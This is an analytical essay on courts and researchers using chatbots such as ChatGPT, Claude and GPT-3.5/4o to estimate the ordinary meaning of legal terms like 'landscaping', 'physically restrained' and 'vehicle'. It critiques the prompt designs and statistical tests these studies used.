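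Newsom takes more seriously the concern that people without ready internet access contribute less to the training text, although he notes that dictionaries also depend on written sources. He tested a related problem by asking ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", and it described only the sled. Merriam-Webster also lists a stocking cap, a sense found mainly in the South and Midland of the United States. Newsom concludes that users may need to adjust their questions to the context. But his court hears appeals from Alabama, Florida and Georgia, where the missing sense could easily matter. A judge who had never heard of it would have no reason to adjust the question, but would find it in the dictionary entry.

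Newsom proposes using models only to supplement dictionaries, grammatical context and the canons of interpretation, and insists that no judge should ask a model for a meaning and then apply the answer mechanically. He advises users to try several wordings and models and to report the range of results. He also suggests repeating a question and counting the answers, as Engel and McAdams did. For older texts, he would like engineers to find a way to limit a query to the language of a particular period. This would matter for a constitutional provision from 1787, but it wasn't necessary for Snell's policy, which dated from 2017.

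Looking back, Newsom decided that his general question about landscaping had been better than the one about trampolines. He writes that a model, like a dictionary, is most useful for showing how people understand a word, and that applying that meaning to particular facts is a different task. This distinction is sensible, but it does not resolve the problem of open texture. A definition tries to state a word's intension, and the parties in *Snell* disagreed about its extension. Someone who accepts ChatGPT's definition of landscaping still has to decide whether a trampoline alters "the visible features of an area of land" in the relevant way.

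### *Deleon* and the thirty definitions

Joseph Deleon handed a convenience store cashier $10 for cigarettes and, when the cashier opened the register, pointed a handgun at him across the counter. The cashier gave him the cash and $40 worth of stamps. The robbery lasted about a minute, and nothing in the record indicates that Deleon touched the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines raise the offence level for a robbery by two if "any person was physically restrained" to help the robber commit the crime or escape. The trial judge applied the increase and sentenced Deleon to 135 months in prison, including 84 for brandishing the gun.

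In the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Deleon* (2024), three appeal judges upheld the sentence increase because the court's earlier decisions bound them. Under those decisions, a robber physically restrains his victims if he leaves them no alternative but to comply. All three judges thought the earlier decisions were wrong. Judge Rosenbaum, joined by Judge Abudu, looked up "restrain" and "physically" separately and concluded that a restraint must concern the body, so a purely psychological one is not enough. Newsom agreed, but he knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he also asked ChatGPT, "What is the ordinary meaning of 'physically restrained'?"

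ChatGPT described someone limiting another person's movement by physical force or with a device. Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave much the same answer, but its wording changed when Newsom repeated the question. This unsettled him, since a printed dictionary gives the same definition every time. On 9 August 2024, he put the question to three chatbots ten times each, in a new chat each time. He could not set the temperature in the free versions he used, so a clerk also ran the question once at temperature zero in OpenAI's Playground, a more technical interface.

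| System | Runs | What the answers contained |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 1, then 10 | Physical force, means or barriers in every answer; small differences in length |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 in one chat, then 10 | Physical force, means or barriers in every answer; varying lists of examples |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | Often holding, tying and locking as examples |
| OpenAI's Playground, temperature 0 | 1 | Physical measures "rather than verbal commands or psychological tactics" |

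Newsom read these answers as consistently requiring tangible force, applied through bodily contact or some device, which fits Rosenbaum's conclusion from the dictionaries. The temperature-zero answer supports him most clearly, because a threat with a gun is close to a psychological tactic.

Claude's answers are less helpful to him. All ten in the main series mention confining someone to a space, usually with a room or cell as the example, and four mention blocking a person's path, which a robber can do without touching anyone. The trial judge had found that the gun "restrained the victim to the space where he was standing", so a prosecutor could quote Claude in support of the longer sentence. The answers don't show how the models would classify the robbery itself, because Newsom chose not to describe it to them and ask. His reason was that he does not put such questions to a dictionary either.

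### Whether the variation resembles variation among people

Newsom gives two explanations for the differences between the answers. The technical one is that companies set their chatbots to vary what they write, because people who use them to brainstorm or draft text want variety. The other is an analogy with people. He writes that the ideal measure of ordinary meaning would be a survey of every living speaker of American English. Their answers about what "physically restrained" means would differ at the margins but share a common core, which Newsom considers the ordinary meaning. Since models learn from what people have written, he expects their answers to vary slightly too, and he counts this in their favour.

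Newsom cautiously suggested that the variation in a model's answers resembles variation among people, but said he was not sure existing models could capture the common core. He had no human answers to compare with the thirty model answers he collected, so *Deleon* contains no evidence that the two kinds of variation match.

It is doubtful that variation among a chatbot's answers reflects disagreement among English speakers. A user can remove most of that variation by setting the temperature to zero, as Newsom's clerk did, without changing how much English speakers disagree. The chatbots' answers also differed mainly in length, layout and choice of examples, whereas a court needs to know whether people disagree about the case before it. Tobia's respondents split almost evenly on whether a canoe is a vehicle, though many on opposite sides would probably have defined "vehicle" in similar words.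 Likewise, a court can't tell from thirty similar definitions of "physically restrained" whether people would nearly all agree about Deleon's robbery or split evenly.

Even for a yes-or-no question, ten runs per model would have been too few to show that a model's answer is stable. If a model answers yes with probability 0.74, the chance that ten independent runs all return yes is 0.74^10, or about 5%. Ten identical answers could therefore come from a model that answers no about a quarter of the time. Thirty identical answers from one model would lower that rate of no answers to roughly one in ten. Ten answers from each of three models would not, because each model has its own probabilities.

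In *Extraordinary Meaning*, Miller (2025) gives a procedure for finding the common core. An interpreter generates many answers and looks for patterns by sorting them into set categories at two levels. This sorting might have drawn attention to the answers in which Claude included blocking a path. It would describe the model's output more exactly than Newsom's reading did, but someone would still have to check the patterns against what people say.

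### Reliability, discretion and the wording of the question

Miller reports that reactions to Newsom's proposal have ranged from enthusiastic to sceptical. Among the sceptics, the legal scholars Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein distinguish a reliability gap, which concerns whether the method gives stable answers, from an epistemic gap, which concerns whether those answers measure what a judge wants to know. Newsom partly addressed reliability in *Deleon* by repeating his question, but he tested only one wording.

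Purushothama and colleagues found that slight changes to the format of a question can lead models to "wildly different conclusions". In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider, Tobia and colleagues (2025) argue that the way companies design and develop chatbots may encourage lawyers and judges to misuse them, accidentally or deliberately. The paper ends with guidance on using models responsibly alongside other tools, so its disagreement with Newsom is mostly about how much an interpreter should rely on a model's answer and how easily an interpreter can go wrong.

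Newsom addresses the objection that lawyers and judges could manipulate models to get the answers they want. He replies that they can already shop around for a convenient dictionary definition, and that nobody thinks courts should give up dictionaries for that reason. He thinks models are probably harder to manipulate, provided that users disclose their research. He also considers whether someone might corrupt the training text, perhaps even an AI company with a lawsuit of its own, but thinks the volume of text makes this difficult and that querying several models would reduce the risk.

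His reply about disclosure works only if the judge reports every attempt. A judge can publish one question and its answer without revealing that he or she tried nine other wordings first. Dictionary shopping has the same defect, but the number of dictionaries is limited, unlike the number of ways to phrase a question.

Even an honest judge has to choose the model, the question and when to stop asking, and these choices affect the answer. In *Snell*, ChatGPT's answer to the trampoline question favoured coverage, while Bard's favoured neither side. Had Newsom consulted only one, he would have had a different impression of how clear the case was. Critics of textualism already complain that judges' choices of method leave room for their political preferences. A chatbot's answer could make the problem worse if readers mistake it for a neutral measurement. Newsom's claim that models involve no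 more discretion than dictionaries may be correct, but it will not reassure anyone who thinks judges have too much discretion with dictionaries.

### Whether the answers reflect how people use words

Even a perfectly stable answer might not describe ordinary usage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs* presents the objections of Thomas Lee, who developed the corpus method with Mouritsen, and the linguist Jesse Egbert. They argue that a text collection's size does not make it representative of any community of speakers. OpenAI has disclosed only that ChatGPT uses publicly available text, licensed material and information from users and human trainers. Readers cannot tell from this disclosure whose English the company meant to capture or how well it succeeded.

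Lee and Egbert add that even representative training text would not be enough. The open question in *Snell* was whether, and how often, the public uses "landscaping" for functional work that does not involve plants. Newsom cites the models' enormous training data and sensible replies, but he gives no figures on that usage. He also concedes that it is "next to impossible" to identify the text behind a particular answer, whereas anyone can read and count the passages in a corpus.

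Newsom's answer that dictionaries are obscure too is fair, but the corpus method is open. Sytsma could therefore repeat Lee and Mouritsen's search and explain why its results had seemed to conflict with Tobia's survey. Nobody can check Bard's answer about trampolines in this way. Google had replaced Bard with Gemini before Newsom's opinion appeared.

In *Snell*, ChatGPT's reply, Bard's reply and the Wikipedia definition quoted in Snell's brief all contain the phrase "visible features of an area of land". This suggests that the models repeated an existing definition instead of distilling one from thousands of ordinary uses. It does not prove that either model drew on Wikipedia, because other websites may use the same words.

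The internet contains both uses of a word and statements about its meaning, and the two can conflict. A gardener who insists that landscaping is about plants may still write "landscaping" on the bill for a patio. A request for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" resembles the questions that dictionaries and encyclopedias answer, so a model is likely to respond in their style. This weakens Newsom's plan to use models and dictionaries together, because agreement between them adds support only if they are at least partly independent. A model trained on dictionaries may simply repeat their definitions.

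### *Ross* and the dog in the hot car

Nine months after *Snell*, ChatGPT appeared in the opinions of another US appeal court, the D.C. Court of Appeals, in *Ross v. United States* (2025). Niya Ross had been convicted of animal cruelty for leaving her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car for about an hour and twenty minutes, with the windows open a few inches, on a day when the temperature reached 98°F (37°C). The court overturned the conviction by two votes to one. The prosecution had not shown how hot the car became or that Cinnamon had symptoms of distress from heat, and the majority held that common knowledge could not replace that evidence.

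Judge Deahl dissented. To test his view that the danger was common knowledge, he asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in such conditions, and it answered with an unqualified yes. His three law clerks asked the same question and each received a yes in slightly different words. Deahl also asked about a 1970 case in which the court had overturned the conviction of someone who left a German shepherd outdoors for about five hours at roughly 25°F (−4°C). ChatGPT replied that the answer depended on several factors.

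These questions were about facts concerning dogs and heat, not the meanings of words. Deahl came closest to a question of classification when he remarked that the prosecution had offered no direct evidence that a dog is an "animal" under the statute and that common sense supplies the link, but he did not put that question to ChatGPT.

Deahl conceded that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good guide to common knowledge, because it can also supply obscure facts, such as that the forty-first element is niobium. He used a direct prompt, asking whether leaving the dog was harmful, but his argument depended on whether most people know that it is. A belief prompt would at least have addressed that question. Newsom faces a milder version of the same problem, because a model asked for a word's ordinary meaning may give a definition that few ordinary speakers would produce.

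Judge Howard, who joined the majority, wrote separately about courts' use of AI. He approved of how both his colleagues had used ChatGPT because neither had handed the decision over to it. He worried mainly about bias and confidentiality. A judge who uploads briefs or a draft opinion to a chatbot might, for instance, reveal who is hearing a case or how the court is leaning.

According to the National Law Review's *DC Court of Appeals Weighs in on Use of Large Language Models* (2025), both the majority and the dissent used ChatGPT to bolster their arguments. The majority had a narrower purpose, which was to show that ChatGPT's confidence was a poor guide to whether the prosecution had proved its case. In an earlier decision, the court had held that the evidence did not prove that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000. The majority asked ChatGPT what a clean, working Intrepid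 would have been worth, and ChatGPT estimated $3,000 to $5,000.

Deahl then asked whether one could say "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the car was worth more than $1,000. ChatGPT replied that this depended on the car's condition, mileage and location and on the market, which was roughly what the court had held. The two sides had asked ChatGPT different questions about the same car, and each got an answer that suited its argument. Readers can see how the questions led to different answers because both sides printed them, as Newsom had recommended.

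## Engel and McAdams: the vehicle question put to GPT-3.5

Newsom had no human answers to compare with his thirty chatbot replies, but Engel and McAdams, whose article he cited, had Tobia's survey. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether each of the survey's 25 objects was a vehicle. Of the four ways they tried asking, only one produced figures reasonably close to the human yes-rates. They then asked about legal rules, purposes and a past decade, for which they had no survey data.

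### A hundred answers for each object

Engel and McAdams wanted a distribution of replies because a model's most probable reply may have a probability below 50%. In one of their examples, three readings of a statute have probabilities of 35%, 33% and 32%, so reporting only the most probable one would leave out the other 65%.

Engel and McAdams chose GPT-3.5 Turbo over GPT-4, the other suitable model OpenAI offered at the time, although GPT-4 did better on most standard tests. People in experiments seldom all give the same answer, and Engel and McAdams feared that GPT-4 had gained accuracy by favouring the most probable reply more strongly, which would hide plausible minority answers. They did not test GPT-4 for this. Greater accuracy need not have this effect, since a model that predicted English speakers' answers well would say yes about half the time for an object on which they split evenly.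 The fear is more reasonable if a company has trained its model to give one correct reply to every question.

Engel and McAdams set the temperature to 1 and collected 100 answers for each object. GPT-3.5 did not always reply with only "Yes" or "No" as instructed, so they requested between 110 and 150 replies and kept the first 100 usable ones. They call this harmless because the model has no memory of its earlier replies, but that shows only that the answers are independent. If the model gave more hedged replies about borderline objects, discarding them made its judgments look more definite than they were.

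The project had 17 tasks, each with 25 objects and 100 answers per object, for a total of 42,500 answers. It cost about $50 and took a couple of days of computing, not counting preparation of the code.

### Asking for the model's own answer

The first prompt was "Is the following a vehicle", followed by the name of the object. GPT-3.5 answered yes all 100 times for eleven objects: the truck, car, bus, automobile, ambulance, golf cart, moped, helicopter, aeroplane, bicycle and memorial truck. It answered no all 100 times for the zip line, the baby carrier and the crutches. If the model had a 3% chance of giving the other answer, 100 identical replies would occur only about one time in twenty, so the other answer is probably very rare, if it occurs at all. Yet a third of Tobia's respondents had said that a bicycle is not a vehicle, and a third had said the same of the memorial truck.

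The model's verdict matched the human majority on all 14 of these objects, but its yes-rates differed from the human ones by 14 percentage points on average. The errors were much larger for three other objects, the wheelchair, the toy car and the drone. The model's yes-rates for these were all above 85%, while the human rates were 51%, 30% and 19%. With this prompt, then, using GPT-3.5 did not preserve the minority answers.

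Engel and McAdams compared the 25 human rates and the 25 model rates with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, without matching them object by object. A low p-value here counts against the model, because it means that the model and human distributions differ. The plain question gave p = .0054.

The second prompt used chain of thought, a technique in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. GPT-3.5 had to define a vehicle and then classify the object. Chain of thought often improves accuracy on other tasks, but here the answers became more extreme, with twelve objects at 100%, and the p-value fell to .0018. The definitions varied. "A movable object designed to transport people or goods" would cover a canoe, but a mechanical device used "typically on roads or other designated routes" probably would not.

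Engel and McAdams found these definitions comparable to dictionary entries, which may help explain the failure. Tobia's participants also departed from ordinary judgments when they had to work from a dictionary definition. Most people presumably judge whether a bicycle is a vehicle without first defining the word.

### Asking what people had said

For the third attempt, Engel and McAdams used a belief prompt. They told GPT-3.5 that 2,835 participants had answered the vehicle question and asked it to estimate, from 0 to 100, the percentage who had said yes. For most objects the replies were scattered over the whole scale, so nearly all the averages were close to the middle, including those for trucks and cars. The test gave p = .0019. Engel and McAdams attribute this to language models' weakness at quantitative reasoning.

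They therefore kept the belief prompt but replaced the numbers with a Likert scale, a set of graded answers: "(almost) none", "very few", "few", "about half of them", "many", "very many" and "(almost) all". This time p was .28, too high to conclude that the distributions differed. Engel and McAdams acknowledge that this does not prove the distributions were the same.

| Prompt | What the model had to give | Pattern of the answers | p |
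|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | Its own yes or no | Unanimous on 14 of 25 objects | .0054 |
| Definition first | Its own definition, then yes or no | More extreme | .0018 |
| Percentage estimate | The share of people who said yes, from 0 to 100 | Averages drawn to the middle | .0019 |
| Verbal estimate | The share of people who said yes, in one of seven phrases | Close for likely vehicles, too high for several others | .28 |

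The model's scores were close to the human rates for objects that most people call vehicles and for some that few people do. The pogo stick scored 15.5 against a human rate of 15%, and the zip line 14 against 10%. But the model scored the toy car, the roller skates and the drone far above the human rates. The drone scored 76, which was 56 points too high.

Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5 to classify objects in both the plain question and the definition prompt, and both failed. In the successful prompt, they asked it to predict how other people had classified the objects, which may or may not amount to having the concept. Asking about other people was not sufficient, because the percentage estimate also did this and performed about as badly as the definition prompt. It may not have been necessary either. Engel and McAdams never asked for the model's own judgment on a verbal scale, for instance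 from "certainly not a vehicle" to "certainly a vehicle", so we can't tell whether the improvement came from the seven phrases alone or from combining them with a question about other people.

The verbal scale also changes what the scores mean. The published averages are consistent with scoring the replies in roughly equal steps, with 0 for "(almost) none", 17 for "very few", 33 for "few", 50 for "about half of them", 67 for "many", 83 for "very many" and 100 for "(almost) all". On this scale, the drone's score of 76 means that the average reply lay between "many" and "very many". Engel and McAdams sometimes write as if 76% of the replies had been yes, or as if the model put the probability that a drone is a vehicle at 76%, but the prompt measured neither.

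How closely GPT-3.5 matches people depends partly on this scoring. Some readers would take "very many" to mean 90% or more. A model that always answered "very few" about crutches would score 17, about three times the human rate of 5%, even though "very few" is a fair description of 5%.

### Choosing the prompt and scoring it on the same objects

Engel and McAdams chose the verbal estimate because it came closest to Tobia's rates for 25 objects. They then offered that same match as evidence that the prompt works. They held out no objects for a separate test, so the result cannot show how well the prompt would work on other words or objects.

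With only four candidate prompts and 100 answers per object, luck probably doesn't account for the rise in p from about .002 to .28. The greater risk is that the prompt happens to suit the word "vehicle" and this particular list of objects. Engel and McAdams could easily have checked this, because Tobia's study had yes-rates for nine other terms, including "weapon", "animal" and "furniture". They could have chosen a prompt using "vehicle" and run it unchanged on "weapon". Even with only the vehicle data, they could have chosen the prompt using twelve objects and tested it on the other thirteen.

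Lee and Egbert make this complaint in the post on The Volokh Conspiracy. In their view, the article shows only that someone who keeps rewording a question can eventually match some of the results of a single survey. They see no reason to expect the resulting prompt to work for other data or another question. Engel and McAdams concede much of this, saying that they used a single benchmark, that their question was whether one noun covers other nouns, and that a different prompt could easily be better than theirs.

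GPT-3.5's training data may also have included text about the survey. Tobia published it in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the belief prompts mention the 2,835 participants reported in his article. The large error for the drone suggests that the model was not simply reproducing his chart, but testing a word from an unpublished survey would have ruled that out.

### The park rule and four others

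The four prompts described so far are the only ones Engel and McAdams could compare with human answers. In the remaining tests, they compared the model's answers under one prompt with its answers under another. Such tests can show that rewording a prompt changes the model's scores, but not that it would change people's judgments in the same way.

The first of these tests added Hart's rule to the verbal estimate. Engel and McAdams scripted the model's question, "Why do you want to know?", and replied, "There is a rule that says: no vehicles in the park." The scores fell for most objects, with the drone's dropping from 76 to 55. They call the difference between the scores with and without the rule weakly significant (p = .075).

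The drop is odd because the prompt still described people who had been asked only whether an object was a vehicle, and a researcher's reason for wanting to know could not change answers they had already given. A model that was only estimating those answers should have given the same score as before. The drone's 21-point fall suggests that the replies combine an estimate of the survey with something else, perhaps a reading of the park rule itself. If so, even the best-performing prompt did not measure only the model's predictions about people.

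Engel and McAdams wonder whether GPT-3.5 implicitly treated the rule as a way to protect visitors from harm, since mopeds and strollers scored higher than drones and wheelchairs. The stroller's score of 71 fits this explanation poorly, because strollers pose little danger to visitors. They quote a 2020 dissent in which Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that no good judge would read a ban on vehicles in the park to cover baby strollers. Only 26% of Tobia's respondents, who weren't told about any rule, called a stroller a vehicle.

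Engel and McAdams next replaced the park rule with four others. One made it a crime to drive a vehicle under the influence of drugs or alcohol, and another made owners liable for accidents even without negligence. A third raised the punishment for violent crime by 30% if the offender used a vehicle, and the last required owners to list their vehicles in a census. The table gives the scores for eight objects and the average for all 25.

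| Object | Park | Driving under the influence | Accident liability | Violent crime | Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 81 | 78 | 75 | 80 | 80 |
| Bicycle | 78 | 70 | 74 | 82 | 78 |
| Moped | 72 | 65 | 60 | 66 | 64 |
| Stroller | 71 | 66 | 68 | 72 | 56 |
| Horse-drawn carriage | 64 | 57 | 50 | 62 | 54 |
| Wheelchair | 57 | 71 | 63 | 59 | 63 |
| Drone | 55 | 59 | 54 | 57 | 48 |
| Crutches | 14 | 20 | 20 | 16 | 17 |
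| Average of all 25 | 63 | 62 | 62 | 64 | 60 |

The kind of object affected the scores far more than the rule did. Trucks scored high and crutches low under every rule, while the scores for several doubtful objects moved by 12 to 16 points. Engel and McAdams see Hart's core and penumbra in this pattern. Some of the movement is probably noise. If individual replies typically varied by 25 points, an average of 100 replies would have a standard error of 2.5 points, and the highest and lowest of five such averages would differ by about 6 points by chance alone. On that assumption, the stroller's 16-point range is probably real, but a range of 6 or 7 points could easily be due to chance.

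Engel and McAdams also report that GPT-3.5 tended to count more objects as vehicles under criminal rules. They find this disturbing because, under the principle of lenity, US courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. They suggest that the training text may reflect harsh American attitudes to punishment. The averages support the reported tendency for the rule on violent crime, which has the highest average, but not for the rule on driving under the influence, which is level with the civil liability rule and slightly below the park ban.

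### Six reasons for the same ban

Courts that give weight to a law's purpose would want to know whether the reason for the park ban changes what "vehicle" covers. In one of the first new tasks they gave their winning prompt, Engel and McAdams added reasons for the ban. They found the results unconvincing because the model rated very many objects as very likely vehicles.

Engel and McAdams wrote a new prompt describing participants who had learned the rule and its official justification, listed five objects to which the rule was meant to apply, and classified a further object. GPT-3.5 had to guess the five objects and estimate, on the same verbal scale, how many participants had placed the further object under the rule. This prompt at least stated that the participants knew the rule. Engel and McAdams preferred it because its results seemed more plausible, but they had no human answers to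 check that impression against.

The scores at the bottom of the list look implausibly high. Crutches scored between 39 and 52, depending on the purpose, and the pogo stick between 36 and 50. The earlier prompt, which included only the park rule, had produced 14 for crutches and 20 for the pogo stick. Taken at face value, the new scores mean that about half of the public would think a ban on vehicles keeps people with crutches out of the park.

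The six justifications for the ban were noise and air pollution, collisions with pedestrians, lack of space, damage to the grass and gardens, crowding by outsiders who pay no local taxes, and loss of beauty. They made little difference to the average score over the 25 objects, which ranged from 62 for noise and pollution to 65 for lack of space. The model was insensitive to the justification even for the bicycle, which scored 80 when the ban was meant to stop noise and pollution, although bicycles cause hardly any of either, and 82 when the justification expressly mentioned collisions with "cars or bicycles".

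Engel and McAdams conclude that stating a purpose makes little difference to GPT-3.5 and, "by implication", to how the public is likely to read the rule. The conclusion about the public does not follow. When Struchiner and his colleagues asked people whether rules had been violated, purpose did affect their answers. GPT-3.5 may not have responded to something that people take into account.

For single objects, none of the differences between purposes that Engel and McAdams tested was significant at the 5% level. The closest was for the pogo stick, which averaged 36 for noise and 50 for collisions (p = .063). These calculations treated each average as a number of yes answers out of 100, although the replies were phrases on a seven-step scale, so the p-values are rough.

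Engel and McAdams point out that anyone who can buy more answers can make almost any difference between two prompts statistically significant. They calculate that the automobile's scores of 78 for collisions and 82 for lack of space would differ significantly with 1,000 answers each (p = .029). The difference matters only if it is large enough to affect the case, which is a legal question. If the law requires an unusually clear statement from the legislature, for example, it may not matter whether 55% or 60% of people would read the text in a certain way.

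### Meaning in the 1950s

Many judges want to know what a word meant when the legislature enacted the text. Engel and McAdams therefore asked what "vehicle" meant in the 1950s, again with the park rule, and used two prompts to separate extension from intension. To show why the distinction matters, they give the example of a newly discovered body in the solar system. No existing list of planets can include it, but a definition of "planet" can still determine whether it is one.

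In the extension prompt, Engel and McAdams asked GPT-3.5 to suppose that 2,835 people in the 1950s had answered the vehicle question. In the intension prompt, they asked it to suppose that people today had first thought about the word's general scope in the 1950s and then decided whether the object fell within it. If the object did not exist then, these people were to reason by analogy.

Scores were generally lower for the 1950s than for the present. Bicycles, canoes, carriages and the memorial truck scored higher under the intension prompt, while golf carts, helicopters and mopeds scored higher under the extension prompt. The drone fell from 55 for the present day to 41 under the extension prompt and 22 under the intension prompt. Engel and McAdams infer that the intension prompt led the model to give more weight to whether an object already existed in the 1950s. If they are right, the prompt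 did the opposite of what an intension should do, which is to allow for things that nobody had yet seen.

The two prompts also differed in whose answers the model had to estimate. One concerned people living in the 1950s, and the other concerned people today thinking about the 1950s, so the gap between the scores may have nothing to do with extension and intension. Nobody can now run the survey that would check either set of scores. Gries, who also looks for a word's intension, uses embeddings trained on American English from the 1950s. His method has its own problems, but its evidence comes from the period, whereas GPT-3.5 was trained mostly on web pages.

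### The drone in court

Engel and McAdams use the drone to show how such scores might help a court. The drone scored 76 for the word alone, 55 with the park rule, and 41 and 22 in the two tests on the 1950s. They conclude that a dispute about drones in the park is a dispute about method, and probably about whether present or past meaning should count. They also think that the clearer a model's answer seems, the more the burden of argument should shift to the party who disagrees.

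But only 19% of the people in Tobia's survey called a drone a vehicle. If the model had matched them, its score would have been low from the start, and the contrast between present and past would have been small or absent. Engel and McAdams also suggest that a court could tell a party who wants to fly a drone in the park that an object would have to be as unlike a vehicle as a pogo stick or a zip line to fall outside the term. In the survey, the drone was close to the pogo stick, which 15% of people called a vehicle. A court that relied on the model would have placed the burden of argument on the party most of Tobia's respondents agreed with.

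Engel and McAdams draw five lessons that are more cautious than this example. They say that nobody should rely on a prompt until it has been tested against a reliable benchmark, and that users should ask each question many times to see the range of plausible meanings. They consider their own best prompt "good enough" for tentative use but say it needs more testing. Other researchers should try prompts they did not consider, and for now courts should use a model's answers only alongside other evidence of meaning. They wanted many more experiments like theirs before such answers entered judicial opinions, but Newsom's first opinion appeared before their article was in print.

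In a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, Lee and Egbert object to the benchmark, denying that survey results are "ground truth" about the ordinary meaning of "vehicle". They add that the probability of a positive reply from GPT-3.5 does not directly measure how people would understand the word in context. Engel and McAdams would accept part of this criticism. They call the survey a "quasi" ground truth, admit that workers on Mechanical Turk do not represent the US population, and say that they would not object in principle to a benchmark from corpus linguistics.

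The objection limits what even a perfect match could prove, but some benchmark is still necessary, because all four prompts seemed reasonable before anyone compared their results with human answers. Without Tobia's data, Engel and McAdams would have had little reason to distrust the plain question, the kind Newsom asked ChatGPT about the trampoline.

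## Kruse: a simulated survey with GPT-4o

Engel and McAdams got their best match with Tobia's survey by asking GPT-3.5 how many people had called each object a vehicle and letting it reply in phrases such as "very few" or "many". Kruse (2025), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, kept the phrases but asked about small groups of imaginary survey takers instead of the whole sample. He used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and the same statistical test. The p-value rose from .28 to .915 (repeated in the journal version, Kruse 2026). He concludes that language models could be a "functionally equivalent method to human surveys", at least for current everyday language. The p-value gives that conclusion very little support, because badly wrong answers could also have produced it.

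Kruse was replying to Gries, who recommends word embeddings over language models. Few judges could calculate embeddings themselves, so each party would hire an expert, and a judge without technical training would have to choose between the experts. Kruse thinks the Supreme Court may be able to accept the cost and delay, but that judges in smaller cases will be tempted to ask ChatGPT instead. He wants to offer them a tool that is more accurate than ChatGPT and almost as easy to use.

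### From 2,835 profiles to 25 yes-rates

Kruse chose ten traits that might affect how someone judges the word "vehicle", including age, education, gender and vehicle ownership. He estimated how common each was among workers on Mechanical Turk, where Tobia had recruited his participants, and generated 2,835 profiles to match those estimates. That number is the total for Tobia's fourth experiment, although only 73 people judged each object. Kruse then sorted similar profiles into about 113 groups of 25 and described each group to the model by its most common traits.

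For each object, GPT-4o predicted what share of each group would say yes, choosing one of seven phrases from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all". Kruse repeated the predictions 50 times at temperature 0.9. He also gave the model a short hint that online survey takers vary in how attentive they are. If all the groups went through all 50 runs, each object's yes-rate averages about 5,650 replies.

Kruse calls the profiles "AI agents" and says the method approximates the individual answers behind Tobia's averages, but GPT-4o estimated percentages for groups rather than answering yes or no as an individual. The method is therefore a belief prompt applied to about 113 small groups instead of one large one.

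The grouping also removes some of the variety that the profiles were meant to supply. The prompt describes a group of 13 women and 12 men as a group of women. Kruse defends the grouping by arguing that Mechanical Turk workers are fairly alike, but if they are, the profiles have less to contribute.

It is also unclear what produced the higher p-value. Kruse changed the model, added the profiles and the hint, lowered the temperature slightly and collected many more replies. He does not report what GPT-4o would have predicted with the same seven phrases and no profiles, so the improvement may be due entirely to the newer model.

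Some of Tobia's participants apparently answered carelessly, so the hint about attention should help the model match his figures more closely. But it may make the predictions less useful to a court, which wants to know how an attentive reader understands a statute.

### What a p-value of 0.915 allows

Like Engel and McAdams, Kruse used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare two lists of 25 yes-rates. The test finds the cutoff at which the lists differ most in how many objects fall at or below it. If that largest difference is k objects and each list has n, the probability of a difference at least that large by chance is

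p = 2 × [C(2n, n − k) − C(2n, n − 2k) + C(2n, n − 3k) − …] / C(2n, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the sum stops when n − jk falls below zero. With n = 25, a difference of 4 objects gives p = 0.915, exactly the figure Kruse reports. A difference of 7 gives 0.285, close to Engel and McAdams's result. The p-value is still 0.078 at 9 objects and falls below 5% only at 10, where it is 0.036.

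A difference of 4 is not especially small. In Tobia's survey, 11 of the 25 objects had yes-rates below 50%, so a model could place from 7 to 15 objects below 50% and still be within 4 of the survey at that cutoff.

The more serious problem is that the test does not account for which object each yes-rate belongs to. If GPT-4o's rates for the truck and the crutches had been swapped, Kruse's p-value would still have been 0.915. The table shows how several invented models would score against Tobia's rates.

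| Invented model | p | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobia's rates, with truck and crutches exchanged | 1 | 7.3 points | 0.56 |
| Tobia's rates in reverse order, so that crutches get the truck's rate, and so on | 1 | 59.5 points | −1 |
| Every rate 15 points too low, but never below zero | 0.29 | 14.1 points | almost 1 |
| Rates of 2%, 6%, 10% and so on up to 98%, dealt out at random | 0.915 | about 36 points on average | about 0 on average |

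The last row reproduces Kruse's p-value without any information about vehicles. It does so because Tobia chose objects ranging from trucks to crutches. The human rates are therefore spread over most of the scale, and almost any other well-spread list will resemble them.

Kruse's predictions are probably far better than these. He reports that his chart shows close agreement on nearly all the objects, and the chart, unlike the test, compares the two rates for each object. But he did not print the predicted rates as numbers, so readers cannot calculate the exact error for each object. A table of the 25 predictions would have been more useful than the p-value.

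The test's sample size is the number of objects, so adding survey takers or model runs does not make it more sensitive. Even with a million replies per object, Kruse would still be comparing 25 numbers with 25 numbers. The test also treats the objects as a random sample from a larger population, but Tobia picked them deliberately.

To show equivalence, rather than just fail to find a difference, a researcher has to decide in advance how large an error is acceptable and then show that the real error is smaller. Suppose a court could tolerate errors of up to 10 percentage points. The usual equivalence test at the 5% level requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between model and people to lie within 10 points of zero. With 73 participants and an object that divides people evenly, human sampling error alone extends that interval by 9.6 points on each side, so only a nearly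 exact match could pass. With about 270 participants per object, that margin would fall to 5 points.

Mean absolute error and rank correlation would both be more useful to a court than the p-value, but neither is enough alone. In the table, swapping the truck and the crutches produces an average error of only 7.3 points, although the model is wrong about each object by 92 points. A court also needs the errors for individual objects, particularly those people disagree about.

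### Whether GPT-4o had already seen the answers

Kruse accepts that GPT-4o's training text may have included Tobia's results but denies that this explains the whole match. He argues that if GPT had learned the averages, Engel and McAdams, who asked for them directly, should have matched them better than he did. Nobody has published the individual answers or the demographic details behind them, so a model could not have memorised those.

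The argument would be stronger if both studies had used the same model, because GPT-4o might be able to reproduce figures that GPT-3.5 could not. Engel and McAdams also printed the exact rates in 2024, whereas Tobia had published only a chart, so the training data of any model trained on later text may include the rates in a more usable form.

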